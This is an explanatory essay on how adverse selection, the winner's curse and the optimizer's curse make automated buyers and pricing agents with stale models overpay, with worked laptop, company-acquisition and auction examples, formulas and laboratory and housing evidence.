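# Adverse Selection Against Automated Buyers and Traders That Act on Outdated Models

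## Adverse selection, the winner's curse and stale models: the basic ideas

Suppose a program makes cash offers on used laptops of a single model, using last month's prices. At those prices, half of the laptops are in good condition and worth $480, while the rest have worn batteries or more serious faults and are worth $320. The program's only information about each laptop is the model name, so it offers every owner $360, which leaves a $40 safety margin below the average value of $400. Owners of good laptops refuse and sell elsewhere, while owners of bad ones accept, so the program pays $360 for laptops worth $320. If a newer model has come out since last month and lowered the value of every laptop by $60, the loss on each purchase grows from $40 to $100.

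Any automated agent that buys, quotes prices or underwrites (takes on someone else's risk for a fee, as an insurer does) by formula can lose money this way. In the example, the counterparty (the person, firm or program on the other side of the deal) knew more than the buyer, and the market had moved since anyone last fitted the pricing formula. Economists have mostly studied the first problem and machine-learning researchers the second, using different terms.

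### Adverse selection and the winner's curse

Adverse selection is the tendency of an offer to attract mostly those for whom it is too generous, because they know something the offerer does not. Insurance textbooks already used the term when George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) gave the idea its standard form. In Akerlof's imaginary used-car market, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car is worth its quality to its owner and 1.5 times that to a buyer, so every car ought to be sold. But buyers cannot tell one car from another, and owners sell only if the price is more than their car is worth to them. At a price of 1, the cars on sale have an average quality of 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer. If the price falls to 0.75, the owners of the best quarter of those cars drop out, leaving cars worth about 0.56 to a buyer. At any price, the cars on sale are worth less to a buyer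 than the price, so no car sells.

Trade would have survived if buyers had valued each car at more than double what its owner did. The collapse also depends on buyers working out what a seller's acceptance implies. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026), a paper on designing markets for AI traders, points out that adverse selection unravels a market precisely when buyers reason correctly about it. Akerlof had in mind buyers who judge quality by "some market statistic", and a pricing formula is a market statistic. A program that offers 1 for every car, and never revises the offer in light of who accepts, keeps paying 1 for cars worth 0.75 on average.

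The winner's curse is the tendency for the winner of a contest over something of uncertain value to be the bidder who overestimated it most. It can arise even when no bidder has secret information, as long as their estimates differ. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel and Levin, 2001) traces the idea to three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, who argued in 1971 that it explained why oil companies had earned so little on offshore leases. They argued that a company's estimates could be right on average across all the tracts it bid for and still be too high on the tracts it won. *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) formally modeled this hypothesis and found that it holds much more generally.

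In an auction with two bidders, the winner learns that the other bidder's estimate was lower. *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's economics prize, describes this as usually "bad news" about the item's value. The reasoning applies to goods with a common value, which are worth the same to whoever wins them. Goods that a firm buys to resell are close to this. It applies less to someone buying a painting to hang at home, because part of the painting's value is the buyer's own enjoyment, which doesn't depend on other bidders' estimates.

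Kagel and Levin warn that economists use "winner's curse" in two senses. Theorists often mean the gap between a bidder's own estimate of the prize's value and what the prize is worth given that the bidder has won. Others mean the losses of bidders who ignore that gap. Every bidder faces the gap, but one who lowers the bid enough to allow for it need not lose money.

### Accuracy over all cases and accuracy over completed deals

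A model's accuracy score averages over every test case. But profit comes only from the cases that end in a deal, and the model's errors in those cases are not representative of its errors overall.

Fan, Si and Zhang (2022) give a simple example in *Calibration Matters*, a study of automated bidding for advertising space. Two adverts each have a true click rate of 0.5. A model independently estimates each rate as 0.6 or 0.4 with equal probability, and the system bids on the advert with the higher estimate. The chosen advert's estimate is 0.6 unless both estimates are low, which happens one time in four, so it averages 0.55. The model is unbiased for each advert, but on average it overstates the click rate of the chosen one by 10%.

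There the buyer's own choice did the selecting. When a seller decides, the seller does it. Take laptops that are all worth $400, and a program that appraises each one from photographs, $40 too high half of the time and $40 too low the other half. Four quantities describe its position:

- The bias, b, is the average error of the estimates, positive when the agent overvalues. Here it is zero.
- The error spread, σ (sigma), is the standard deviation of those errors, a measure of how widely they scatter. Here it is $40.
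- The margin, m, is the amount by which the agent sets its offer below its own estimate. Say it is $20, so the offers are $420 and $340.
- The seller's discount, d, is how far below true value a seller will go in return for a quick, certain sale.

If the owners know what their laptops are worth and are in no hurry, d is zero. They accept the $420 offer and reject the $340 one. The average error is still zero across all appraisals, but across purchases it is $40 too high. The margin covers half of that, so the program loses $20 on every laptop it buys. If the owners instead need cash today and will take $70 less than their laptops are worth, they accept both offers. The program loses $20 on one laptop and gains $60 on the other, for an average gain of $20, which is the margin it set. The forecasts and their accuracy score are the same in both cases, so the difference in profit comes entirely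 from which owners accept.

The agent's own records are an incomplete check on this because they contain outcomes only for the deals it made, a problem statisticians call selective labels. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail hearings, where a judge has every defendant's criminal history but can observe reoffending only among those released. For a buyer, resale prices accurately measure past profit on the laptops it bought, but provide little information about the ones it failed to buy, which it would need before changing its offers. Scoring the model against all public sales has the opposite fault, since that sample includes many laptops whose owners would never have accepted the agent's offers.

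### Three ways the market can move

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the cases it is now applied to. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines it formally as any change in the joint probability distribution of the inputs, X, and the outcome, Y. For a buyer, X is the description of the good and Y is what the good turns out to be worth. A stale model is a model, price or quote still in use after the conditions behind it have changed. Calendar age is a poor guide to staleness, because a dealer's quote on a fast exchange can go stale in well under a second, while a house-price model can go stale over a few months, like the one behind Zillow Offers, the home-buying business that the American property site Zillow shut down.

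The mix of cases can change, as when more of the laptops on offer are old or come from offices rather than homes, but any given laptop is worth the same as before. Machine-learning researchers call this covariate shift or virtual drift. It tends to increase σ, because the model was trained on few examples of the newly common kind.

The value of the same case can change over time, which is usually called concept shift or real drift. For example, a laptop that used to sell for $400 now sells for $330 with an identical description. When prices fall, this pushes b above zero.

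The counterparties' alternatives or knowledge can also change. For example, a rival buyer opens and pays more, or a website starts showing owners what their laptops would sell for. The laptops and their values stay the same, so a classification based on X and Y alone has no separate category for this kind of change, which alters who accepts the offers. A new rival shrinks d because owners no longer need to give up much for a quick sale, and better-informed owners can more easily spot the offers that are too high.

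Only a change of mix reliably shows up in a model's inputs. A change of value may not, because an alarm computed from the inputs alone can't change its distribution unless the distribution of the inputs changes. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) makes this argument and reports a test in which pure changes of value moved every one of its warning measures by exactly zero. Confidence scores do not solve the problem. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves, for models that rank stocks, that under a pure change of value no summary of error predictions computed from the inputs does better than chance. Even when the inputs do move, they are not enough to determine the error rate, since the same new inputs can be consistent with two different error rates, depending on the kind of shift. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data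 to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) concludes that nobody can estimate accuracy on new cases without assuming something about the shift.

This matters because values can change while the recorded inputs stay the same. Such changes are common in tabular data, the rows and columns that most pricing models use. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes them to missing variables and hidden confounders (unrecorded causes that affect both the inputs and the outcome). *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, found plenty of attention to drift in inputs and predictions, but only two sources that monitored the relationship between inputs and outcomes.

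An alarm can detect a change only if it shows up in the program's inputs, X. If the laptop program takes last week's sale prices as an input, part of a price fall becomes a change in X, and an alarm can detect it. The same is true of battery health if it is an input.

The description of the goods also doesn't show a change among the counterparties, unless the change affects who asks for a quote. The change can affect the acceptance rate, which is the share of the agent's offers that counterparties take, and the agent has that figure long before it resells anything. But a rise in the acceptance rate is ambiguous, because it may mean that a rival has closed or that the market has dropped below the agent's prices.

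Because owners choose which offers to accept, a stale model's losses when prices fall are not offset when prices rise, even if prices rise as often as they fall. In the earlier example of $400 laptops and unhurried owners, suppose prices fall by $70 and the model is not updated, so that b becomes $70. The program still offers $420 and $340 for machines now worth $330, and every owner accepts. The average loss per purchase rises from $20 to $50 and the number of purchases doubles, so the total loss per hundred offers rises from $1,000 to $5,000. If prices had risen by $70 instead, the owners would have refused both offers, and the program would have bought nothing and lost no money.

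### What autonomy adds

Human buyers, like those in Akerlof's model, also suffer adverse selection, but an autonomous agent can spend more money before anyone intervenes. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) describes Project Deal, an experiment in which about seventy employees of the AI company Anthropic told agents running on its Claude model what they wanted to buy or sell and at what prices, then left the agents to trade. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. At about $20 a deal, nobody could lose much, but the same arrangement could be used for larger sums.

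High volume usually reduces the effect of a buyer's pricing errors, because independent errors cancel out over many purchases. Under adverse selection, sellers refuse the offers that are too low, so the buyer's underestimates don't offset its overestimates. Buying ten thousand laptops instead of ten makes the average loss more predictable but no smaller.

A program that applies a fixed rule also gives the same answer to the same inputs, so people can study it. Keeping the rule secret is a weak defence, according to *Strategic Classification* (2015), because outsiders can often learn a rule from its decisions. Someone selling a laptop to an automated buyer, for instance, might resubmit it with different photographs until the offer goes up. Such adaptation breaks the statistical patterns that justified the rule. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) argues that the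 outcome depends on how often each side updates relative to the other. A firm that refits its model monthly updates more slowly than sellers who swap tips daily.

An agent therefore causes some of the shift it meets. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the data at time t as a mixture, (1 − α)D(θ) + αP. D(θ) is the population's response to the deployed model θ, P is the outside world's contribution, and α, between 0 and 1, is the outside world's share. Both α and P can change over time. They show that retraining on the latest data keeps up as long as people do not react too strongly to the model and the outside world changes slowly. When the outside world changes abruptly, retraining can fall badly behind. However, their learner trains each round on the full distribution of cases and outcomes. A buyer learns the value only of what it bought, so it is worse off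 than their result suggests.

The agent also gets feedback late, and it keeps committing money while it waits. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that most card fraud comes to light within days, but insurance claims take months to years. A program that buys 50 laptops a day and resells each one after 40 days owns 2,000 of them before the first resale. If it loses $50 on each, it is already facing a $100,000 loss before it has any outcome to retrain on.

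## How a pricing error turns into a loss when the seller decides

The laptop program misjudged individual machines and dealt with owners who knew more than it did. Better-informed owners can cause a loss even for a buyer that makes no forecasting mistake. Samuelson and Bazerman (1984) isolated this effect in *The winner's curse in bilateral negotiations*, using an exercise called "Acquiring a Company".

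Company A wants to buy Company T, whose value depends on an oil exploration project. Under its present managers, T could be worth anything from $0 to $100 a share, with every value equally likely. T would be worth 50% more than that value under A's management. A has to offer a single price before it knows the drilling result, but T's managers will know the result when they reply. They accept any price that is at least what T is worth under their own management.

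If A offers $60, T's managers accept when the company is worth $60 or less to them, which happens 60% of the time. Those companies are worth an average of $30 to their owners and $45 to A, which has paid $60. For any bid B up to $100, the companies A buys are worth an average of B/2 to their owners and 3B/4 to A, so A loses a quarter of what it pays on average. A's best bid is therefore zero, even though a company with any value above zero is worth more to A than to its owners.

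The buyer's profit on a deal is the surplus minus the excess. The surplus is how much more the company is worth to the buyer than to its owner, and the excess is how much more the buyer pays than the least the owner would have accepted. At a bid of $60, the surplus averages $15 and the excess averages $30, so the buyer loses $15 on average.

Samuelson and Bazerman also wrote a version in which T is worth $30 more to A than to its current owner, whatever its value. A bid of $30 then succeeds 30% of the time. When it succeeds, it exceeds T's value to the owner by $15 on average, so A makes an average of $15 per purchase. A bid of $60 only breaks even, because the average excess rises to $30. A can therefore profit by bidding low enough, which isn't possible when the surplus is proportional to T's value, because a low bid then attracts only low-value companies, on which the surplus is small.

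### What people bid

Most people who try the original exercise bid far too much. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) reports results for 123 people who played without money at stake and 66 who played for money. In both groups, more than 90% bid above zero, and a majority bid between $50 and $75. They typically reasoned that the company is worth $50 on average to its owners and $75 to the buyer, so any price in between would benefit both sides. This reasoning uses the average value of all companies, but the buyer acquires only those whose owners accept the bid.

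Practice helps bidders very little. Thaler describes an experiment in which 69 MBA students played 20 rounds for money and saw the company's true value after each one. Five learned to bid a dollar or less, and the rest showed no sign of learning. Casari, Zhang and Jackson (2015), in *Same Process, Different Outcomes*, reviewed nine experiments and found none in which a reasonable amount of experience eliminated the problem. In the harder version of their own experiment, values ran from 21 to 120. On average, a bid of 42 made money and any bid above 63 lost money. Among 15 people deciding alone, 70% of bids were in the losing range at the start and 68% at the end.

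People keep overbidding partly because individual results are misleading. With values from 0 to 100, an accepted bid still makes a profit one time in three, whenever the company's value to its owner is more than two-thirds of the bid. In *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, Bereby-Meyer and Grosskopf (2002) made the payoffs less variable, which reduced overbidding but did not eliminate it. Participants overbid even when told the expected profit of each bid, which suggests that some of them enjoyed the gamble.

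Buyers have trouble working out what a successful bid implies about value, even when there is no seller whose behavior they must predict. In *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, Charness and Levin (2009) replaced the seller with 100 cards with values from 0 to 99. Participants named a bid and then turned over one card. If the bid was at least the card's value, they paid the bid and received 1.5 times the value. The best bid was still zero, but average bids were between 29 and 39 depending on the session. When the only possible values were 0 and 99, between 30% and 59% of bids were zero. Charness and Levin then showed other people four of the possible bids as plain lotteries, with the gains, losses and odds already worked out, and about 80% chose the right one.

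Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019), in *Failures in Contingent Reasoning*, found that uncertainty itself accounts for much of the difficulty people have in finding the most profitable price. When a single firm was equally likely to have a low or a high value, 19.5% of participants consistently named that price. The share was 41.5% when there were two firms for sale, one certain to have the low value and one the high, and participants had to name one price for both, even though the calculation was the same.

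Economists call a buyer who makes this mistake "cursed". *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) models people who correctly predict how often others will take each action but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the others know. In the extreme case, the buyer treats the seller's acceptance as unrelated to the item's value. *Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) also studies this case.

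A developer can easily build a pricing program that does this. One model forecasts what an item is worth, and another forecasts the chance that the seller accepts each offer. The program then picks the offer that maximises the chance of acceptance times the forecast profit. For Company T, that means maximising (B/100) × (75 − B), which gives a bid of $37.50. The program forecasts a profit of $37.50 on each purchase but loses $9.38 on average. Both models are perfectly accurate, so testing each one separately would not reveal the problem.

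The same design can also produce offers that are too low. Cohen and Li work through experiments by Charles Holt and Roger Sherman, who changed the range of possible values. When the company was worth between $1.50 and $6.00 to its owner, a buyer who ignored selection would bid $3.56, though the best bid was $3.00. When it was worth between $0.50 and $1.00, that buyer would bid $0.81, though the best bid was $1.00. A higher bid in the second case would have bought more companies and better ones, but a buyer who ignores selection overlooks the improvement in quality. Participants bid too high in the first case and too low in the second, and missed the best bid by somewhat more than a buyer who ignored selection would.

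### A model for a buyer that estimates each item

Company A knew nothing about the particular company it was bidding for, but an automated buyer usually has an estimate of each item's value, with some error. The four quantities from the laptop example (the margin m, the seller's discount d, the bias b and the error spread σ) are enough to calculate how often sellers accept and what the buyer earns. All four are easiest to use as percentages of the item's true value.

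Call the true value V and the error in the agent's estimate e. The agent offers its estimate minus its margin, or V + e − m. The seller knows V and accepts any offer of at least V − d. A deal therefore happens when

V + e − m ≥ V − d, which simplifies to e ≥ m − d.

In this model the seller's decision depends only on the agent's mistake, whatever the true value is. For instance, if the margin equals the discount, sellers accept every offer based on an overestimate and refuse every offer based on an underestimate.

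The next step is to find how often the error is that large. Assume the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean b and standard deviation σ. The cutoff m − d then lies

a = (m − d − b)/σ

standard deviations above the average error, or below it if a is negative. Φ(a) is the standard notation for the share of a bell curve that lies below a, so the acceptance rate is 1 − Φ(a).

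Sellers accept only the offers with errors above the cutoff, so the average error on those offers is larger than b. To find it, write φ(a) for the height of the bell curve at a, and define

λ(a) = φ(a)/(1 − Φ(a)).

This ratio is the average distance above the centre, in standard deviations, of the part of the bell curve above a. For the upper half of the curve, where a = 0, it is about 0.80. The average error on the agent's purchases is therefore b + σλ(a).

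On each purchase the agent gets an item worth V and pays V + e − m, so its profit is m − e. The average is m − b − σλ(a). The definition of a can be rearranged to give m − b = d + σa, and substituting this produces

average profit per purchase = d − σ(λ(a) − a).

The agent's average profit per purchase is again the surplus minus the excess. The surplus is d, because the agent values the item at V and the seller would part with it for V − d. The excess is the average amount by which successful offers are above the seller's minimum. The agent would keep all of d if it could offer each seller exactly that minimum, but its errors prevent this.

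### Four cases

In this example, every item is worth $100, so 1% equals $1, and the margin and the discount are both $5. The table starts with an unbiased agent whose error spread is $5, then changes one thing at a time.

| Case | Acceptance rate | Average error on purchases | Profit per purchase | Profit per 100 offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: σ = 5, b = 0, d = 5 | 50% | +4.0 | +1.0 | +51 |
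| Model overvalues by 3 (b = 3) | 73% | +5.3 | −0.3 | −21 |
| Errors spread more widely (σ = 8) | 50% | +6.4 | −1.4 | −69 |
| Sellers need the agent less (d = 2) | 27% | +6.1 | −1.1 | −29 |

In the base case, a is zero and λ(a) is 0.80, so the average excess is 5 × 0.80, or 4.0, which leaves a profit of 1.0. The business is profitable, but four-fifths of its 5% margin covers the overestimates that sellers accept. Someone who knew that the model was unbiased but overlooked selection would expect to keep the whole margin.

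If, for example, prices have fallen 3% since the model was last fitted, it overvalues by 3. With a 5% margin, the agent then loses 0.3 on each purchase, rather than keeping the 2% that simple subtraction suggests, because a falls to −0.6 and the average excess rises to 5.3. A bias of about 2.4 is enough to eliminate the profit. If the model instead undervalues by 3, the agent gains almost nothing over the base case. It makes 1.9 on each purchase, but only 27% of sellers accept, so it earns $53 per 100 offers, compared with $51.

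A change in the mix of goods could widen the error spread to 8, and a new source of quick cash for sellers could cut the discount to 2. In both cases the model still values the goods correctly on average, but the agent loses more per purchase than when it overvalues everything by 3.

### Bias, uncertainty and the seller's discount

Changing the margin can completely undo a bias. The formula depends on the margin and the bias only through their difference, m − b, so an agent that overvalues by 3 can raise its margin from 5 to 8 and return to the base case, with 50% of sellers accepting and a profit of 1.0. This works only if the bias is about the same on every item and somebody knows what it is.

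The agent's purchases don't reliably show whether its model is biased. In the base case the model has no bias, but resale prices would show that the agent had overvalued what it bought by 4% on average. Suppose its operators take this for bias and subtract 4 from every estimate. The acceptance rate drops from 50% to 21%, and the new purchases still look overvalued, by 2.8%. Another such correction lowers acceptance to 9%. The process never settles, because sellers always choose from the upper end of the remaining errors. Each purchase becomes more profitable, but the agent ends up buying almost nothing.

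Growing uncertainty is harder to notice than bias. When σ rises from 5 to 8, a profit of $51 per 100 offers becomes a loss of $69, but the acceptance rate stays at 50%. It doesn't change because the margin equals the discount and the bias is zero, which makes a zero at any σ. Sellers still accept the half of the offers based on overestimates, but the overestimates are bigger. With a margin of 8 and a discount of 5, however, the same rise in σ would lift the acceptance rate from 27% to 35%. The acceptance rate can therefore reveal some changes, but a steady rate doesn't show that the agent is safe. In the table's example, the margin would have to rise to about 9.5 for the agent to break even at the higher σ, and only 29% of sellers would then accept.

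A fall in the seller's discount lowers the acceptance rate, which an operator may misread. If acceptance drops from 50% to 27%, the operator may conclude that the offers have become uncompetitive and cut the margin from 5 to 2. This brings acceptance back to 50% but raises the loss on each purchase from 1.1 to 2.0 and the loss per 100 offers from $29 to $99. Acceptance fell because the surplus shrank, and higher offers only give more of that surplus to sellers.

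If the discount is zero, no margin breaks even. An informed seller with no reason to hurry never accepts less than the item is worth, so the agent never buys at a profit. The formula shows the same result: profit becomes −σ(λ(a) − a), and λ(a) is always greater than a because the average of everything above a cutoff exceeds the cutoff. A wider margin makes the losses smaller and rarer. With σ at 5 and a margin of 10, the agent buys from 2.3% of sellers and loses an average of 1.9 per purchase. This agent is in the same position as Company A, whose best bid was zero.

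An agent of this kind therefore profits only from the discount that sellers accept for a quick sale. Better forecasting can only reduce how much of that discount the agent loses to pricing errors. With perfect estimates it could keep the full 5%, but it would earn nothing if sellers no longer wanted a quick sale.

### Other kinds of error, seller and competition

The model assumes normally distributed errors, fully informed sellers and no rival buyers. Real markets depart from all three assumptions, and each departure changes the results differently.

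When errors follow a bell curve and the discount is positive, a wide enough margin always prevents an average loss. The curve's tails are thin, so as the cutoff rises, the errors that still exceed it bunch just above it. Some models make occasional large mistakes, such as missing a dead motherboard that doesn't appear in the photographs. These can be represented by the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails than the bell curve. With Laplace errors and a σ of 8, the errors above the cutoff exceed it by about 5.7 on average, however wide the margin, so an agent facing a discount of 5 can't break even. If the tails are fatter still, widening the margin eventually increases the loss on each purchase, because the few offers that sellers accept come from the worst mistakes. An agent whose errors have fat tails gains more from inspecting goods, or refusing unusual ones,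 than from lowering every offer.

The agent does better when sellers know less. Suppose sellers judge their own goods with an error spread of 5, the same as the agent's, and the two sets of errors are unrelated. Half of the sellers still accept in the base case, but some now accept because they undervalue what they own, and the agent's profit per purchase rises from 1.0 to 2.2. Even with no discount, the agent would earn about 0.4 per purchase at a margin of 5. Differences in how urgently sellers need cash have the same effect, because acceptance then depends less on the agent's error. How much sellers know has to be measured separately for each market, as economists have done for houses sold to home-buying companies.

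The agent can lose money even when sellers share its mistake. If prices have fallen by 3% and the sellers haven't noticed either, they don't lower the price they will accept, and the acceptance rate stays at 50%. The agent's profit per purchase falls by the full 3, from 2.2 to −0.8. Informed sellers would have accepted more often, which would at least have revealed the fall in prices.

Competition between buyers increases the selection, because an offer must both satisfy the seller and beat the other offers. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026), which trains bidding programs on simulated takeovers, includes a game in which two bidders receive separate noisy signals of a company's value. The higher bidder is then subject to the winner's curse. The same is true if a second agent joins the base case, with the same margin and error spread but independent errors, and sellers take the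 higher offer. Each agent then buys from 37.5% of sellers instead of 50%, and its profit per purchase falls from 1.0 to about 0.5, even though its forecasts are as accurate as before.

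## How beating rivals, or choosing the best of many estimates, leads to overpaying

In the two-agent version of the base case, where sellers still knew what their goods were worth, competition halved the profit on each purchase. Rivals can cause overpayment through the winner's curse even when the seller knows nothing about the item's value.

Capen, Clapp and Campbell, the engineers who described this in 1971, worked for the oil company Arco. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, their job was to avoid a repeat of a sale in which Arco strained its budget for a couple of years by winning everything it bid on. In these sales, each company submitted one sealed bid for the right to drill a tract, and the highest bidder paid what it had bid. A tract's oil is worth about the same to any company, but nobody knows how much there is before drilling.

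Geologists' estimates can differ widely. In one Alaskan sale, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million, according to Pacific Standard's *There's a Name for Why the Winners in an Auction Often Overpay*. The engineers calculated that the winners could have bid a third less and still won four out of five of their leases. These figures show how much more optimistic the winners were than their closest rivals, but they don't prove that the winners paid more than the leases were worth.

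### How the overestimate grows with the number of bidders

Suppose n resellers bid for a pallet of returned laptops that is worth the same to all of them. Each reseller's estimate has an independent error that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −A and A. On average, n random points divide an interval into n + 1 equal gaps. This interval is 2A long, so each gap averages 2A/(n + 1), and the highest error lies one gap below the top:

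average highest error = A − 2A/(n + 1) = A(n − 1)/(n + 1).

The highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.6A with four bidders and 0.75A with seven, where A is the largest possible error. If the pallet is worth $40,000 and estimates can be wrong by up to $5,000, that average is $3,000 with four bidders and $3,750 with seven.

A bidder should therefore work out what the pallet is worth if its own estimate is the highest, because otherwise another bidder wins. If the bidder has no other information about the value, the answer is its estimate minus A(n − 1)/(n + 1). For a reseller whose estimate is $42,000, this comes to $39,000 with four bidders and $38,250 with seven. This is the most the reseller can bid without expecting a loss. The limit falls as rivals join because having a higher estimate than six rivals is stronger evidence of an overestimate than having a higher estimate than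 three.

A bid at that level only breaks even, so a bidder that wants a profit has to bid less. Kagel and Levin give the equilibrium for this auction, the bidding rule that no bidder can improve on while the others follow it. Under this rule, everyone bids almost exactly A below their estimate, except near the ends of the range of possible values. With four bidders, $3,000 of that $5,000 margin offsets the winner's overestimate and $2,000 is profit. With seven, $3,750 offsets the overestimate and $1,250 is profit. The margin hardly changes as bidders join because the profit falls by as much as the overestimate grows. In auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the equilibrium bid does fall as bidders join.

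A stale model can also change how often the agent wins. Suppose four resellers all bid $5,000 below their estimates, the pallet's value falls by $2,500, and only one reseller's model misses the fall. That reseller then wins half of the auctions instead of a quarter, and its average profit per pallet won drops from $2,000 to about $360. If the value falls by $5,000, it wins 73% of the auctions and loses an average of about $1,150 per pallet. If all four models miss the $2,500 fall, each reseller loses an average of $500 per pallet but can't detect the problem from its win rate, which is still a quarter.

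### What people do in laboratory auctions

In *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, Bazerman and Samuelson (1983) had MBA students bid for jars of coins and paper clips. Each jar was worth $8. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01, so winners lost about $2 on average.

Kagel, Levin and their colleagues ran more controlled versions. They drew the value at random and gave each bidder a private estimate with a known maximum error. After every auction, bidders saw the true value and everyone's estimates and bids. Bidders started with some cash and dropped out if they lost it all. In their first nine auctions, novices lost an average of $2.57 per auction, whereas equilibrium bidding would have earned them $1.90. About 82% of winning bids were above the break-even level, and 41% of bidders went bankrupt. Professional bidders from the construction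 industry made the same mistake in auctions where the lowest bid won.

Experience helped more here than in the company exercise, but what bidders learned in small groups did not carry over well to larger ones. Bidders who had already taken part in at least one series made an average of $4.32 per auction in groups of three or four, but lost an average of $0.54 in groups of six or seven. They raised their bids in response to the extra competition, even though the break-even bid had fallen. When the experimenters announced the lowest estimate to these larger groups, the seller's revenue should in theory have risen. Instead it fell by about the same amount, $1.79 per auction, because the most optimistic bidders became more cautious.

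Bidders who had taken part in at least two earlier series of auctions rarely bid above the break-even level. They made money, but in one set of auctions with seven bidders they earned only about a fifth of the equilibrium profit.

Robert Hansen and John Lott objected that players who could lose no more than their starting cash had a reason to gamble. Kagel and Levin replied that nearly all the players had enough cash to make overbidding a bad gamble. Barry Lind and Charles Plott then repeated the experiment with players who had agreed to work off any losses by photocopying and running errands, and found much the same overbidding.

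Companies get slower and less complete feedback than these players, and their staff can undo a correction. A geologist told Kagel that when his oil company's bidding department began cutting its bids and winning few leases, the geologists raised their estimates. Evidence from lease sales is harder to interpret. Kenneth Hendricks, Robert Porter and Bryan Boudreau found that in early American offshore sales, leases that attracted seven or more bidders lost money on average. They thought it more likely that companies had allowed correctly for the selection but expected fewer rivals, since most tracts drew fewer than six bids. An automated bidder could make the same error. If every reseller in the pallet auction bids the break-even amount for four bidders and seven turn up, the winner loses an average of $750.

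### Houses bought in bidding wars

Researchers can also look for overpayment in resale prices. Choi, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *The Winner's Curse in Housing Markets*, studied about 14.2 million sales of detached houses in 30 American states between 2000 and 2018. They couldn't see how many people had bid for each house, so they counted any sale above the list price as a bidding war. As a check, they searched the selling agents' descriptions and found the word "deadline" seven times as often in these sales as in the others.

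About 6.3 million of the houses later sold again. After controlling for zip code and the quarters of purchase and resale, bidding-war buyers earned 1.3 percentage points a year less on their houses than other buyers; the average return was 5.1%. Over a typical 6.3 years of ownership, that is equivalent to overpaying by 8.2%. Bidding-war buyers were also 1.9 percentage points more likely to default on their mortgages, in a sample where 8.3% of buyers defaulted.

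The 8.2% is a gap between two groups of buyers, so it may overstate how far the winners paid above true value. The study's model predicts that a lone buyer will bargain the price below what the house is worth. If so, part of the gap comes from other buyers' discounts. Some houses may also have sold above the list price because the seller deliberately set it low.

Another possibility is that the winners knowingly paid extra for houses they particularly liked. Choi and colleagues argue that such buyers would stay longer, whereas bidding-war buyers sold 53 to 59 days sooner. But excluding buyers who defaulted shrinks the difference to 13 to 18 days, which is small for people who typically stay more than six years. The gap in default rates was also not statistically significant for purchases made between 2013 and 2018, when rising prices allowed owners in difficulty to sell instead of defaulting.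 The March 2025 version of the study is a draft, and its section on real-estate agents' experience has no results yet. The lower returns are the firmer finding, since they appear in 29 of the 30 states.

### The optimizer's curse: overpaying without rivals

An agent can overpay even without rivals or informed sellers if it compares many options and takes the one that looks best. Suppose a program searches ten listings for laptops that are all worth $400 and priced at $420. Its estimates of their value have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $40. The highest of ten such errors averages about 1.5 standard deviations, so the best-looking laptop appears to be worth about $462, and the program buys it and loses $20. The chance that at least one estimate exceeds the price rises from 31% with one listing to 97.5% with ten.

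James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof that it affects any set of unbiased estimates. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's error, which averages zero. So the average error on the chosen option can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the agent might choose wrongly.

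The overestimate is smaller when the options' true values differ more, because the option with the highest estimate is then more often the best one. Smith and Winkler simulated choices among three options with equally spaced true values and varied the gap between them. When the true values were identical, the chosen option fell short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. The average shortfall was 0.54 when neighbouring values were one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they were three apart. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after finding a mistake in their simulation.

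Their remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average before comparing the options, which statisticians call shrinkage. Let μ (mu) be the average true value of the kind of item on offer and τ (tau) the standard deviation of those true values. If the values and the errors both follow normal distributions, then

adjusted estimate = μ + k × (estimate − μ), where k = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

If laptops of this kind average $400, τ is $30, and σ is $40, then k is 900/2,500, or 0.36. A laptop that the program values at $460 gets an adjusted estimate of about $422. In the example of ten identical laptops, τ is zero, so every adjusted estimate is $400 and the program correctly buys nothing.

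The adjusted estimate is the average true value of laptops that would receive the same original estimate. It already accounts for everything the program uses to choose, so picking the highest adjusted estimate adds no further bias. Shrinkage can also change which laptop the program picks. If a technician has inspected a second laptop and valued it at $440 with a σ of only $10, k is 0.9 and the adjusted estimate is $436, higher than the first laptop's $422.

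All this assumes that μ and τ describe the agent's current market. Suppose the average value has fallen to $330 but the agent still pulls its estimates towards $400. Even if the original estimates are unbiased, the adjusted ones are too high by an average of 0.64 × $70, or about $45. An agent that sets τ too high removes only part of the optimizer's curse. In simulations for *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), simple shrinkage did best when its assumptions were correct and got worse as the true values moved away from the assumed average.

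The correction can be large. In *SAGE* (2026), AI agents repeatedly rewrote a prompt and kept versions that scored well, for an apparent combined gain of 29.4%. The researchers warn that this figure is too high, and they reduced it substantially because measurement noise exceeded the true variation between versions.

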